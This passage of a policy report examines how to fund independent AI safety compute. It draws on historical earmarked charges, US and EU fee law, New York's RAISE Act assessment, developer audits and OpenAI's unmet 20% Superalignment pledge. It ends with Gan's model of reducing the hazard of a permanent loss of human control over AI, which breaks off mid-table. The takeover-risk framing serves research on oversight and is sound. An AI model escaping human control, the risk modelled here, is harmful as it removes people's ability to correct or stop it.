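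- **April 1998:** Judge Thomas Hogan ruled that the 30% was an illegal tax. The registrants could have received refunds of up to $50 million, according to Bloomberg News' *Part of Internet Fee Is Ruled an Illegal Tax* (1998).
- **Weeks later:** Congress approved the charge retroactively, in section 8003 of an emergency spending law.
- **Later in 1998:** The district court dismissed the case because of the new law.
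- **May 1999:** An appeals court upheld the dismissal, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

*Did ICANN lose its financial independence?* reproduces a statement in which the plaintiffs complained that Congress had added section 8003 in a closed meeting at the administration's request. The section treated the 30% as if Congress had ordered it from the start. In October 1998 a senator insisted that Congress had approved a fee, not a tax (Congressional Record, 1998), but the distinction made no difference to the people hoping for refunds.

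The appeals court assumed, without deciding, that the charge was a tax. It held that Congress can approve afterwards what it could have authorised beforehand, as long as this doesn't interfere with rights people have acquired in the meantime. It relied on a 1907 Supreme Court decision about import duties. The court also rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the other 70% of the fee exceeded the cost of registration, because the law they relied on covers services provided by government agencies, and Network Solutions was a private company.

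Tech Monitor (1998) put the fund at about $62 million when the district court dismissed the case. Section 8003 required the NSF to deposit the remaining money in the Treasury and credit it to the NSF's research budget for networking projects, including the Next Generation Internet. Domain name buyers, many of them businesses, therefore paid for university networks. The amount of new capacity this bought is hard to know, because Congress might otherwise have paid for some of the same links out of general revenue.

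Computerworld's *U.S. Supreme Court dismisses domain name fee case* reports that the NSF said it ended the charge because the fund had enough money, not because of the lawsuit. If so, this was a rare case of an earmarked charge ending once it had raised enough. But the fund had "enough" partly because nobody had decided what to buy before the money arrived. A safety levy should start with a list of projects and a body that can approve them, or its growing balance will attract lawsuits and other uses.

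### A surcharge for gas research

In the 1970s the United States was short of natural gas, and federal regulators thought that the industry was doing too little research. The industry responded in 1976 by founding the Gas Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that planned research and paid laboratories and universities to carry it out. The results would help gas customers everywhere, so no single company had much reason to pay for them. The same problem holds back spending on safety compute.

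A uniform surcharge on gas carried by interstate pipelines paid for the work from 1978 to 1992, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997). The commission, which regulates interstate pipelines, approved the institute's programme in advance. Each member pipeline then owed a fixed share of the yearly budget and added the surcharge to its customers' bills. In 1991 the rate was 1.51 cents per thousand cubic feet, which supported a budget of $200 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GRI proposes new R&D surcharge tied to market*. That is more than $450 million in today's money, so the surcharge paid for a research programme larger than the example facility.

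Customers didn't always agree that they benefited. In 1981 an appeals court accepted that research on furnaces and water heaters could help customers by saving gas. In 1989, in a case brought by large industrial customers, the same court told the commission to examine more carefully whether the people paying for such research would benefit from it within a reasonable time. Those customers returned to court two years later, according to Wald's opinion in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. FERC*.

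The surcharge worked while regulated pipelines could pass on its full cost. In the late 1980s, competition let many customers demand discounts. Suppose a pipeline normally charged 40 cents to carry a unit of gas, plus 1.5 cents for research, and a customer bargained the total down to 39 cents. The pipeline still owed the institute 1.5 cents, so it kept only 37.5 cents. A competitor that didn't belong to the institute could charge the same 39 cents and keep all of it.

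Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research* reported pipelines' complaints that their shareholders were now paying a charge meant for gas customers. United Gas Pipe Line and ANR Pipeline left the institute for this reason. At an illustrative gas price of $2, the 1.5-cent surcharge was less than 1% of what a customer paid for gas, but it mattered much more to a pipeline, which earns only the price of transport.

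The commission approved a compromise in 1993 to prevent more departures. A pipeline that gave a discount could take it out of the research surcharge first, and owed the institute only what was left. In the example, a customer who bargained the total down from 41.5 cents to 41 still paid one cent for research, and one who got it down to 40 paid nothing. Customers with no other supplier got no discounts and paid in full, so the cost of research shifted towards those with the least bargaining power.

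By 1997 the commission considered this arrangement a failure. It proposed a compulsory surcharge on all gas carried by interstate pipelines, whether or not they belonged to the institute, with no discounts. The money would fund research that helped customers in general, such as work on safety and the environment. The institute had identified about $90 million of such projects in that year's programme. Companies could choose whether to fund the rest, estimated at $45 million to $70 million. William Hogan, a professor who sat on the institute's board, told the commission that voluntary funding would collapse because every company would wait for the others to pay.

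In 1998 pipelines, producers, large customers and consumer advocates instead settled on a surcharge that would fall steadily and disappear by the end of 2004. It raised $688 million over the seven years, according to a trade group of fertiliser makers quoted in the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004). That is about $98 million a year, or half of the 1991 budget before adjusting for inflation.

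In 2004 the institute's successor, the Gas Technology Institute, asked for a new surcharge of 0.56 cents per unit to raise $48 million a year. It argued that it was a different organisation and had never signed the settlement. The commission rejected the application, ruling that a change of name didn't release the successor from its predecessor's promise. It noted that the Gas Technology Institute had taken over the old institute's members and work, and had spent the surcharge money for four years.

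The evidence on results is thin. The commission believed that the institute's technologies had lowered the cost of gas and saved energy. The American Gas Association told the commission that gas had 67% of the market for heating new homes, the highest share ever, and gave most of the credit to better technology. But the association represents gas companies, and the price of gas compared with electricity and oil must also have mattered. The institute calculated the benefits and costs of its own projects and found many more that deserved funding, but it had an interest in that result. An organisation that spends a safety levy should pay outsiders to evaluate its work from the beginning, since it may have to defend the charge 20 years later.

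### Comparing the charges with a safety levy

| Charge | Did payers use what it bought? | Did the charge base last? | Did the money produce capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tax, since 1956 | Mostly | Yes, but the rate lost most of its value | Yes, a national road network |
| Airport passenger charge, since 1990 | Mostly | Yes, apart from a sharp fall in the pandemic | Yes, terminals and airfield projects |
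| ANS pool, from 1990 | Some might have | No, there was almost no surplus | Very little |
| Domain-name charge, 1995–1998 | Mostly not | Yes, until the NSF ended it | Probably some university links |
| Gas research surcharge, 1978–2004 | Indirectly, through better technology | No, competition wore it away | Research, with uncertain benefits |

Of the five charges, the two that still exist fund roads and airport terminals that their payers use. Five charges are too few to prove that this is why they survived, and the gas surcharge lasted 26 years without that advantage. Even drivers and passengers have not accepted a higher rate for decades. Payers seem to tolerate a charge when they use what it buys, but this doesn't seem to make them willing to pay more.

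AI companies would make little use of the facility they paid for, except to test some models. A safety levy is therefore closest to the gas surcharge, which paid for research with widely spread benefits. Dividing a fixed total among a few developers would repeat the gas industry's original method, in which each pipeline owed a set share. That method broke down because pipelines could leave the institute and some of their competitors had never belonged to it. A safety levy needs to cover every large developer that competes for the same customers, including foreign ones that sell in the country, without letting any opt out.

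A levy of this kind would still be easier to bear than the gas surcharge. It would take about 0.05% of the largest companies' planned investment, whereas the surcharge was large enough to affect which pipeline customers chose.

The fuel tax is collected from a few large suppliers. That approach should work at least as well for compute, since there are far fewer frontier developers than fuel suppliers. Congress could also avoid the domain-name fund's legal trouble if it imposed the charge by statute before anyone collected it.

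The same annual revenue would support much less borrowing for AI chips than for airports, because a set of chips might stay useful for only about five years. With $45 million a year, the airport can repay a loan of $690 million over 30 years, but only about $195 million over five. A levy can still support multiyear rental contracts, but it can't fund decades of capacity up front as the passenger charge does.

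Letting payers influence projects is also more dangerous for safety compute than for airports. When airlines persuade an airport to change its plans, the worst result is usually a smaller terminal or less competition. AI developers would pay for tests of their own models, and a test that finds a serious danger can delay a product worth billions. They can reasonably check that the operator isn't wasting their money, but they shouldn't choose which models it tests or what it looks for.

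## Making the levy lawful and keeping the money for its purpose

A judge ruled against the domain-name charge because an agency had imposed what he considered a tax without asking Congress. Anyone designing a levy for safety compute has to settle who may impose it before billing starts. In the United States, that depends mainly on who benefits from the money.

### Fees, taxes and who may impose them

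In American law, a fee pays for something that the payer gets and other people don't, while a tax pays for something that benefits the public. The Supreme Court drew this line in 1974, in *National Cable Television Association v. United States*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had charged cable companies 30 cents a year per subscriber to recover the cost of regulating them. It relied on a 1952 law that lets federal agencies charge for their services. The Court held that an agency can use this law to charge a company only for the value of the service to that company. Much of the FCC's regulation served the public, so the agency couldn't use the law to pass on that part of the cost.

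If a developer asks the example facility for a private test of a new model, the price is a fee. A federal agency could charge it under the 1952 law, although the money would normally go to the Treasury unless Congress directed it to the facility. A compulsory charge to pay for interpretability tools that anyone can download looks like a tax, because the tools benefit the public.

The line can be hard to draw, and Justice Elena Kagan called it a "morass" in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). For example, banks pay for deposit insurance, which helps them attract customers but also protects depositors and the wider economy. Independent testing could similarly benefit AI developers by making customers trust their products, but developers that paid nothing would benefit too.

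A clear statute would avoid most of the argument over whether a levy is a fee or a tax. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline*, a 1989 case about pipeline safety charges, the Supreme Court held that Congress may let an agency recover costs that don't directly benefit the payers, whether the charge is called a fee or a tax, if it makes that intention clear. The Constitution also requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House of Representatives, but the Court decided in 1990 that this doesn't apply to a charge that funds a particular programme. A safety levy could therefore probably start in either chamber, though starting it in the House would remove the doubt.

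### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Chip prices change too quickly for Congress to set the levy every year, so the law would have to let an agency work out the rate. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* is the best guide to how much freedom the agency can have.

The case was about the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every company that provides telecommunications services across state lines has to contribute. Each quarter the FCC calculates what share of its revenue a company owes:

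contribution factor = the fund's expected costs ÷ the companies' expected revenue

If the costs are 25% of the revenue, a company with $100 million of revenue pays $25 million. The rate for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2%. The law sets no rate or maximum and requires only that contributions be "sufficient" for the programmes.

Consumers' Research, a non-profit, argued that the contributions were taxes and that Congress can't delegate its power to tax without setting a numerical limit. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected this argument in June 2025. The Court had already refused twice, in 1928 and 1989, to apply a stricter rule to taxes than to other powers that Congress delegates. Requiring a numerical limit would also threaten the charges that pay for much of American bank regulation. The limit may also be too high to have any effect, since Congress could allow the FCC to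 collect up to $5 trillion.

The majority applied its usual test: whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Only two laws have ever failed it, both in 1935. Kagan reasoned that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, so the agency must raise enough money for the programme but no more than it needs. That limit only works if the law also defines what the money is for. The Universal Service Fund passed because the law names the beneficiaries and restricts the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and widely used. Companies' payments have also risen only modestly after inflation, from $7.4 billion in 1999 to $8.4 billion in 2024.

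The law should tell the agency to collect enough to give outside researchers up to 87.6 million GPU-hours a year for evaluation and interpretability, and should define who counts as an outside researcher. This would be much harder to challenge than an instruction to collect "enough to make AI safe", which sets no clear limit on the amount. The agency could then use the FCC's formula, which gives the rate of about 0.05% calculated earlier for the four largest companies. If their investment doubled, the rate would halve and the facility would still receive $350 million.

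Three justices disagreed. Neil Gorsuch wrote for them that the FCC's power was a "quintessential tax" and that Congress had wrongly let the agency decide how much to collect, according to *Supreme Court Rules That Universal Service Fund Satisfies Non-Delegation Test, Is Constitutional* (2025) by HWG, a law firm that represented a group defending the fund. A future Court could adopt that view. A simple way to protect a safety levy is to include a maximum, for example $500 million a year, rising with the chip price index. That would just cover the bad year described earlier, when a jump in chip prices pushed the facility's costs to $490 million.

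The ruling also helps a government that wants an outside organization to run the fund. A private non-profit company, owned by an association of telecommunications companies, manages the Universal Service Fund and prepares the estimates used to set the contribution factor. The Court accepted this because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can change its estimates. The operator of a safety facility could likewise prepare the budget, as long as a government agency made the final decision on what developers pay.

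### What New York's assessment could pay for

From 1 January 2027, New York will charge the largest AI developers for the cost of regulating them. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share, under section 1428 of the N.Y. General Business Law (*Large frontier developer disclosure*). The state's Department of Financial Services divides its costs pro rata among the developers. If a developer doesn't pay, the department can impose a penalty equal to the amount owed.

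The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. At the speed assumed earlier, that is about 69 million GPU-hours on H100s, or almost 80% of the example facility's yearly capacity. The act defines a large frontier developer as one that had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

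The assessment covers "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the developers' obligations under the act, which are mostly to provide information. Developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessments of the risks from models they use internally. A new office in the department will review the incident reports and, from 2028, write an annual report.

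The office might be able to use the assessment to pay for some evaluation compute. The act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer says its model can't carry out serious cyberattacks and an outside researcher disagrees. Hacking tests would be a reasonable way to decide whether the attorney general should investigate. The exercise priced earlier cost at most $14,200 per model, which could easily count as a cost of administering the act.

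A large testing programme would be harder to defend. No section expressly lets the office test models or demand access to them, so developers could object that it was charging them for work the legislature never authorised. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* points out that the department has broad power to make rules, but rules usually fill in the details of a law rather than add a duty as large as evaluating every frontier model.

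Open interpretability research is even further from anything the act requires. The annual report may include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, but permission to write about a subject is a weak basis for spending $30 million on research into it. If New York wanted the assessment to pay for more, the legislature could add a duty to evaluate frontier models or support research on them. The compute would then be a cost of administering the act, so the existing assessment could cover it.

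The act contains no formula for the shares. If the office cost $6 million a year and three developers paid for it, a developer with 1% of their combined revenue would owe $2 million if the shares were equal, but $60,000 if they were proportional to revenue. The department already divides its costs among insurers in proportion to their premiums, so shares based on revenue would fit its existing practice. The department would still have to decide whether to count all revenue, only AI revenue or only sales in New York.

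Federal law may also override the state's. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a light national standard, and the administration has since asked for legislation that would override such laws. DWT thinks New York's law could be a prime target. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order doesn't override state law by itself, because a challenge still needs action by an agency or a court. The New York assessment can only pay for administering the New York act, so if Congress or a court removed the act's obligations, the department would have little left to charge for. A facility that signs multi-year contracts therefore shouldn't depend on this money alone.

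### The European supervisory fee

Since 2023, the European Union has charged large online companies an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. Under its Digital Services Act, the fee applies to providers of platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. These services have extra duties, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them directly.

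The Commission estimates what supervision will cost the following year. It says it divides the total among the services, adjusting each share for the number of users and for how much of the year the rules applied to the service. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year (European Commission, 2023), and the other providers make up the difference.

Suppose supervision costs €40 million and three companies each run one service, with 50 million, 100 million and 250 million users. Their shares are €5 million, €10 million and €25 million. If the company with the most users made a profit of only €20 billion, its fee can't exceed €10 million. The other two then have to cover the missing €15 million, which doubles their fees to €10 million and €20 million if their own profits are high enough. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has.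 Meta and TikTok complained about this, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

Under a cap on this basis, four companies that each earned $100 billion would owe at most $200 million between them, leaving the example facility $150 million short.

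Meta and TikTok won their court cases in September 2025, but for a different reason. The Commission had distrusted the companies' own user figures and made its own estimates using data from two outside firms. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that a common method was lawful and even sensible, but found that the Commission was wrong to attach it to each company's bill. Because the number of users determines the fee, the method belonged in a delegated act, a type of EU regulation that the European Parliament and member governments can block before it takes effect.

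The companies still didn't get their money back. The General Court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and an immediate refund could have left the Commission unable to do its job. So the court kept the fees in place until the Commission corrected the procedure, which it had to do within 12 months of the judgment becoming final. The Commission appealed, so that period had not begun by March 2026. By then eleven cases about the fee were pending, involving Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat.

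The Commission still hadn't adopted a regulation on counting users by November 2026, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). In a separate case, Stripchat put its users at about 31 million, partly by leaving out visitors who looked at only one page, while the Commission put them at about 62 million. The company later changed its figure to about 37 million. In October 2026 the General Court held that the Commission could reject the company's adjustment if it gave sufficient reasons. A levy based on compute spending would invite similar disputes about rented chips, shared data centres and machines abroad, so the counting method should be in the law or in a formal regulation from the start.

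The fee pays for technical capacity. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the supervision that fees cover cost €42.6 million in 2025, split almost evenly between staff and other expenses. The other expenses included computer systems, forensic equipment and €1 million for the EU's own centre for research on algorithms. The EU's ordinary budget paid another €3.6 million for tasks outside the fee's purpose, such as general guidance. Open research for everybody's benefit would probably belong in the ordinary budget too.

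The Commission had expected to spend €58.2 million, so 27% of the estimate was left over, partly because it hired people later than planned. It will take this surplus into account when it estimates the costs for 2027. All providers paid the next round of fees, €54.8 million, on time, even though several were challenging it in court.

One AI service now falls under these rules. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, which makes OpenAI liable for the fee. The fee pays for supervising ChatGPT as an online service, not for testing the models behind it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their developers, but it created no annual supervisory fee for them. The EU could create one by copying the existing fee, preferably with a different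 cap.

### What drug companies' fees bought

Drug regulation has the longest experience with this kind of charge. By the early 1990s, American drug companies and patients were complaining that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took too long to decide on new drugs. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge the companies, on condition that it used the money to speed up reviews. In fiscal 2025, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million.

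The fees paid for hundreds of extra FDA staff, and the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by Congress's audit office. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the extra staff explained much of the improvement and that the source of the money mattered little. This supports paying for capacity, but it doesn't show that a fee is better than general taxation.

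Drug companies worried that Congress would cut the FDA's ordinary funding once the fees came in. The law therefore requires the FDA to return the fees if that funding falls below its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. The FDA can also use the fees only to cover increases in the cost of drug reviews since 1997. These conditions protected drug reviews better than the rest of the agency. When Congress didn't fully fund pay rises, the FDA cut staff in other areas, according to the same audit report.

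Copying the refund rule would be dangerous for safety compute. Drug companies lobby Congress to keep the FDA's budget above the minimum because they want their reviews to go ahead, but an AI developer might be happy to see a testing facility close. If the $350 million levy depended on the American testing centre keeping its $10 million budget, an opponent could end the levy by cutting the budget to $9 million. Copying only the other condition would be safer. The levy could then pay for additions to existing public work but couldn't replace it. Congress could still cut the $10 million, but it couldn't use levy money to fill the gap, and the facility would stay open.

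Critics say the fees have made the FDA too close to the industry. The fees pay for roughly two-thirds of its work on human drugs, and the power to charge them expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the companies. The early targets were mainly about review speed, and until 2002 the FDA couldn't use the money to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale.

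Some evidence suggests that the deadlines cause harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons. The estimate is imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The FDA disputed the data, but a larger study by Carpenter and other colleagues in 2012 found a similar pattern of safety problems.

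Defenders of the fees reply that a company pays the same whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, and that it can't choose its reviewer. The overall rate of safety withdrawals barely changed, from 3.1% of drugs approved between 1985 and 1992 to 3.5% of those approved between 1993 and 2000. The two findings can both be right, since deadlines might have caused mistakes in rushed cases while the extra staff prevented them in others.

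Negotiating over deadlines would be the worst feature for a safety levy to copy. A developer about to release a model would like a promise of results in two weeks, and the facility could keep that promise most easily by running shorter tests. Shorter tests can miss dangerous abilities, as the British institute's hacking results showed. If the law sets any targets, they should cover test quality as well as speed.

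### A fund without a facility

The Nuclear Waste Fund collected tens of billions of dollars for a facility that never opened. In 1982 Congress decided that the federal government would bury the waste from nuclear power stations and that the stations' customers would pay for it. Utilities paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, and the Department of Energy agreed to start taking the waste by 31 January 1998.

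Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site, against strong opposition from the state. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, but the department kept collecting the fee. In 2013 a federal appeals court told the department to propose cutting it to zero. The department had defended the fee with estimates ranging from a $2 trillion shortfall to a $4.9 trillion surplus, which the court considered too wide a range to be of any use. Collection stopped in May 2014, more than 16 years after the missed deadline. Customers had paid about $12 billion in that time, at roughly $750 million a year.

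The fund still holds more than $40 billion. Utilities have had to store the waste themselves, and the government has paid them more than $10 billion in damages. Taxpayers covered the damages because a court ruled that the department couldn't use the fund to pay for its own delay.

The earmark preserved the balance in the accounts, but the department could spend the money only when Congress approved it in the annual budget. Under the budget rules, the fees automatically reduced the deficit, while spending on the site had to compete with other programmes under yearly limits. This gave Congress a reason to collect the money and leave it unspent. But more spending authority would not have ended Nevada's opposition.

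An AI facility could avoid this with permanent authority to spend what the levy raises. In a 2024 case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress can fund an agency without a yearly vote, as long as a law identifies the money's source and purpose. Renting chips is also much easier than burying nuclear waste. But a lack of suitable chips or developers' refusal to give access to their models could still delay the facility, so collection needs to stop on a set date if researchers have received no compute by then.

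### Audits that developers pay for

A government can avoid creating a fund by ordering developers to buy the testing themselves. Illinois took a step in this direction in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. The EU already requires outside audits of very large online services, and the second round covered 23 of them, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

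One advantage of audits is that no public money changes hands, so nobody can divert it and the dispute over fees and taxes hardly arises. The developer also has the chips and the model in the same place, which solves the auditor's access problem.

However, an audit can cover much less than a shared facility. Checking whether a developer followed its own safety procedures may rely mostly on documents and interviews and use few GPU-hours. Even a full set of model tests would cover only one company's products. Developers would have no duty to pay for interpretability tools that everybody can use, or for research into better tests.

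The auditor also has a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays it. An auditor that finds serious problems may lose the contract to one that finds fewer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed price from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and those factories polluted less.

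AI audits could work in the same way. Each developer would pay a fixed price to the regulator, which would choose the auditor and have another team repeat some of the tests. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year for an audit, plus 10% for repeat tests, the regulator would have $5 million a year to check the auditors' work. The experiment doesn't show how well this would transfer to AI, since pollution is much easier to measure than a model's dangerous abilities, and the few firms able to test frontier models may all want work from the same developers. Paying through the regulator also turns the audit price into a government charge, so it needs clear authority in law.

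Audits and a levy can be combined. Each developer would pay for audits of its own models, and the levy would fund the independent retests and the open research. The levy might then be smaller than $350 million, depending on how much evaluation work moved to the auditors.

### A drafting checklist

The table applies these cases to the example facility. The amounts and dates are illustrative.

| Clause | What the law could provide | What it guards against |
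|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Up to 87.6 million GPU-hours a year for evaluation and interpretability by researchers independent of the developers, in addition to existing public work | A vague purpose that lets other programmes take the money, as happened to the domain-name fund |
| Account | A separate account that keeps its own interest, with a ban on transfers to other programmes | Use of the levy to reduce the deficit |
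| Spending authority | Permanent authority to spend the revenue on the stated purpose and to sign contracts of up to three years | A growing balance that nobody may spend, as in the Nuclear Waste Fund |
| Rate formula | Next year's costs divided by the payers' compute spending, with a maximum of $500 million that follows chip prices, and the counting method in the law or a formal regulation | A court ruling that the agency had too much freedom or used the wrong procedure |
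| Refund | Lower charges the next year if the reserve exceeds seven months' spending, and full repayment of unspent money if researchers have no compute within two years | Payment for a facility that never opens |
| Expiry | An end after ten years unless Congress renews the levy, with an outside evaluation in the eighth year | A charge that outlives its usefulness, or frequent renewals that give payers too much influence |

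The refund clause should also cover mistakes in the calculation. If a court finds that the agency miscounted a company's chips, the agency should recalculate the bill and repay the difference, but the company should remain liable for the levy. Otherwise, one successful lawsuit could cut off funding for the whole facility, an outcome the General Court wanted to avoid in the TikTok case.

The expiry date needs care because the facility will have contracts that run beyond it. If a third of its capacity comes up for renewal each year on three-year contracts, then just after a renewal it owes suppliers about two years' spending, or $700 million. The five-month reserve would cover only about $146 million. Rather than end the levy outright, the law could stop new contracts at the expiry date and reduce the levy as existing ones run out. The levy would fall to about $233 million in the first year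 afterwards, $117 million in the second and nothing in the third.

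## Requiring developers to set aside compute

A levy can pay for chips, but it can't give outside researchers the weights of a closed model. A developer could instead reserve a share of its own compute for safety work, so that researchers can use the weights on the developer's machines. Such promises can easily fail, as the best-known one shows.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to that. Kahn relied on six anonymous people who knew the team's work, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put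 the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

The team got its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but Kahn's sources said executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the team's two leaders, had enough influence to argue for more, but he stopped working there after joining a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Five sources said the shortage then got worse, while another said it had been bad from the start. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, the other leader, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

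The pledge was also too vague to enforce. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The promise could mean 20,000 chips in each of the four years, or 5,000 a year, a quarter as much. It could also mean 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. On that reading, OpenAI could have been on schedule when it disbanded the team.

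The promise was smaller still because "secured to date" limited it to chips the company had secured by 2023. If the company's stock of chips doubled every year, even the generous figure of 20,000 chips would be only 2.5% of the total by the fourth year.

A pledge that outsiders could check would specify the number of GPU-hours per quarter and the type of chip, and would give safety jobs the same priority as commercial ones. Someone outside the company would also have to check it.

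### Minimum shares and published results

A law could set the shares instead. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, would require developers to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, which makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, mainly wants to slow capability research once AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Serving customers would let developers keep earning money during the slowdown. Developers could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside non-profits.

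The hard part is deciding what counts as safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and easier to sell. The developer also knows far more about its experiments than a regulator does.

The AI Futures Project would therefore give auditors the simpler task of checking whether the developer published the work. By default, the developer would publish the code and results of everything it ran on the safety compute. A developer that used this compute for capability research would be giving its discoveries to its competitors.

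This weakens the temptation to cheat but doesn't remove it. The law requires the developer to use the compute anyway, so using it for capability research costs nothing extra, and the developer can use the discovery too. A company that spends $20 billion a year on compute would gain $200 million from a method that made its machines 1% more productive, even if all its rivals gained too. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability research. It would raise the minimum to about 25% once the rules were producing safety results without much progress in capability.

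Publication also makes the research less relevant. A developer that has to publish its code won't want to use its newest algorithms in a safety experiment, because competitors would learn them. Its researchers may study an older or simpler system than the one that worries people. The proposal tries to limit this by exempting some code in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors to approve further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure the developer still published any progress in capability.

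Evaluations would need an exemption of their own, since a developer can train its next model on published test questions.

The AI Futures Project considers a private version almost as promising. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the developer could gain by using the results in its products. The minimum share would depend on that gain. This keeps the research relevant, but auditors would have to make the judgments that publication was supposed to avoid.

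The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, prefers to wait for evidence of danger. Under its proposal, also from August 2026, the government would first define thresholds for severe risk from AI systems that do AI research. One example is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute from the riskiest research to safety research, to protecting society against new AI abilities, or to serving customers. IFP sets no percentages and would have the American testing centre draw up guidelines.

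The conditional version costs developers very little if the dangers never appear, so people who disagree about the risks may find it easier to accept. But it reserves no compute until a threshold is crossed, and researchers can't quickly make up for years of missed work. A small permanent set-aside that grows after a threshold is crossed would give them earlier results to build on.

### Who should give up the compute

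Giving safety work more compute leaves less for other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether the extra compute should come from serving customers or from capability research.

Gan models a single developer during a period of rapid progress. The period begins when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer initially uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

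The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan adds up the risk over the whole period to get the total hazard, H, which gives the probability of catastrophe:

probability = 1 − e^(−H)

At full speed H is about 1.39, so the probability is 75%. Part of the hazard builds up with every month that a dangerous system exists, and part comes with each increase in ability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all the hazard still to come. The speed at which this knowledge grows depends on the share of compute that goes to safety:

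speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because staff learn from models already in use, and the other half has diminishing returns. Tripling the share of compute set aside for safety from 5% to 15% therefore speeds up learning by only 37%.

A regulator wants to make the catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. No new level of ability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival catch up. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. That value grows with the square root of their compute, so they reach the limit when they give up 22% of their compute. Their share of compute then falls from 45% to 35.2%, and the safety share rises from 5% to 14.8%.

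Taking the compute from customers leaves new abilities on schedule, while taking it from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days per percentage point. The delay gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each new ability, but it also exposes people for longer to the dangerous systems that already exist. With Gan's numbers, the extra preparation time outweighs the longer exposure, and a percentage point taken from research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers.

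The delay also affects customers, who wait longer for better models and for extra compute. When the period ends, the developer no longer needs chips for capability research and can use them to serve customers. How much the wait for compute matters depends on the share of compute that customers can use afterwards. Gan calculates that if this share is above 63.5%, taking compute from customers reduces the hazard with a smaller loss than taking it from capability research. Below that threshold, the reverse is true.

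| Source of the extra safety compute | Customers' share afterwards | Hazard removed per unit of lost services |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Any | 0.084 |
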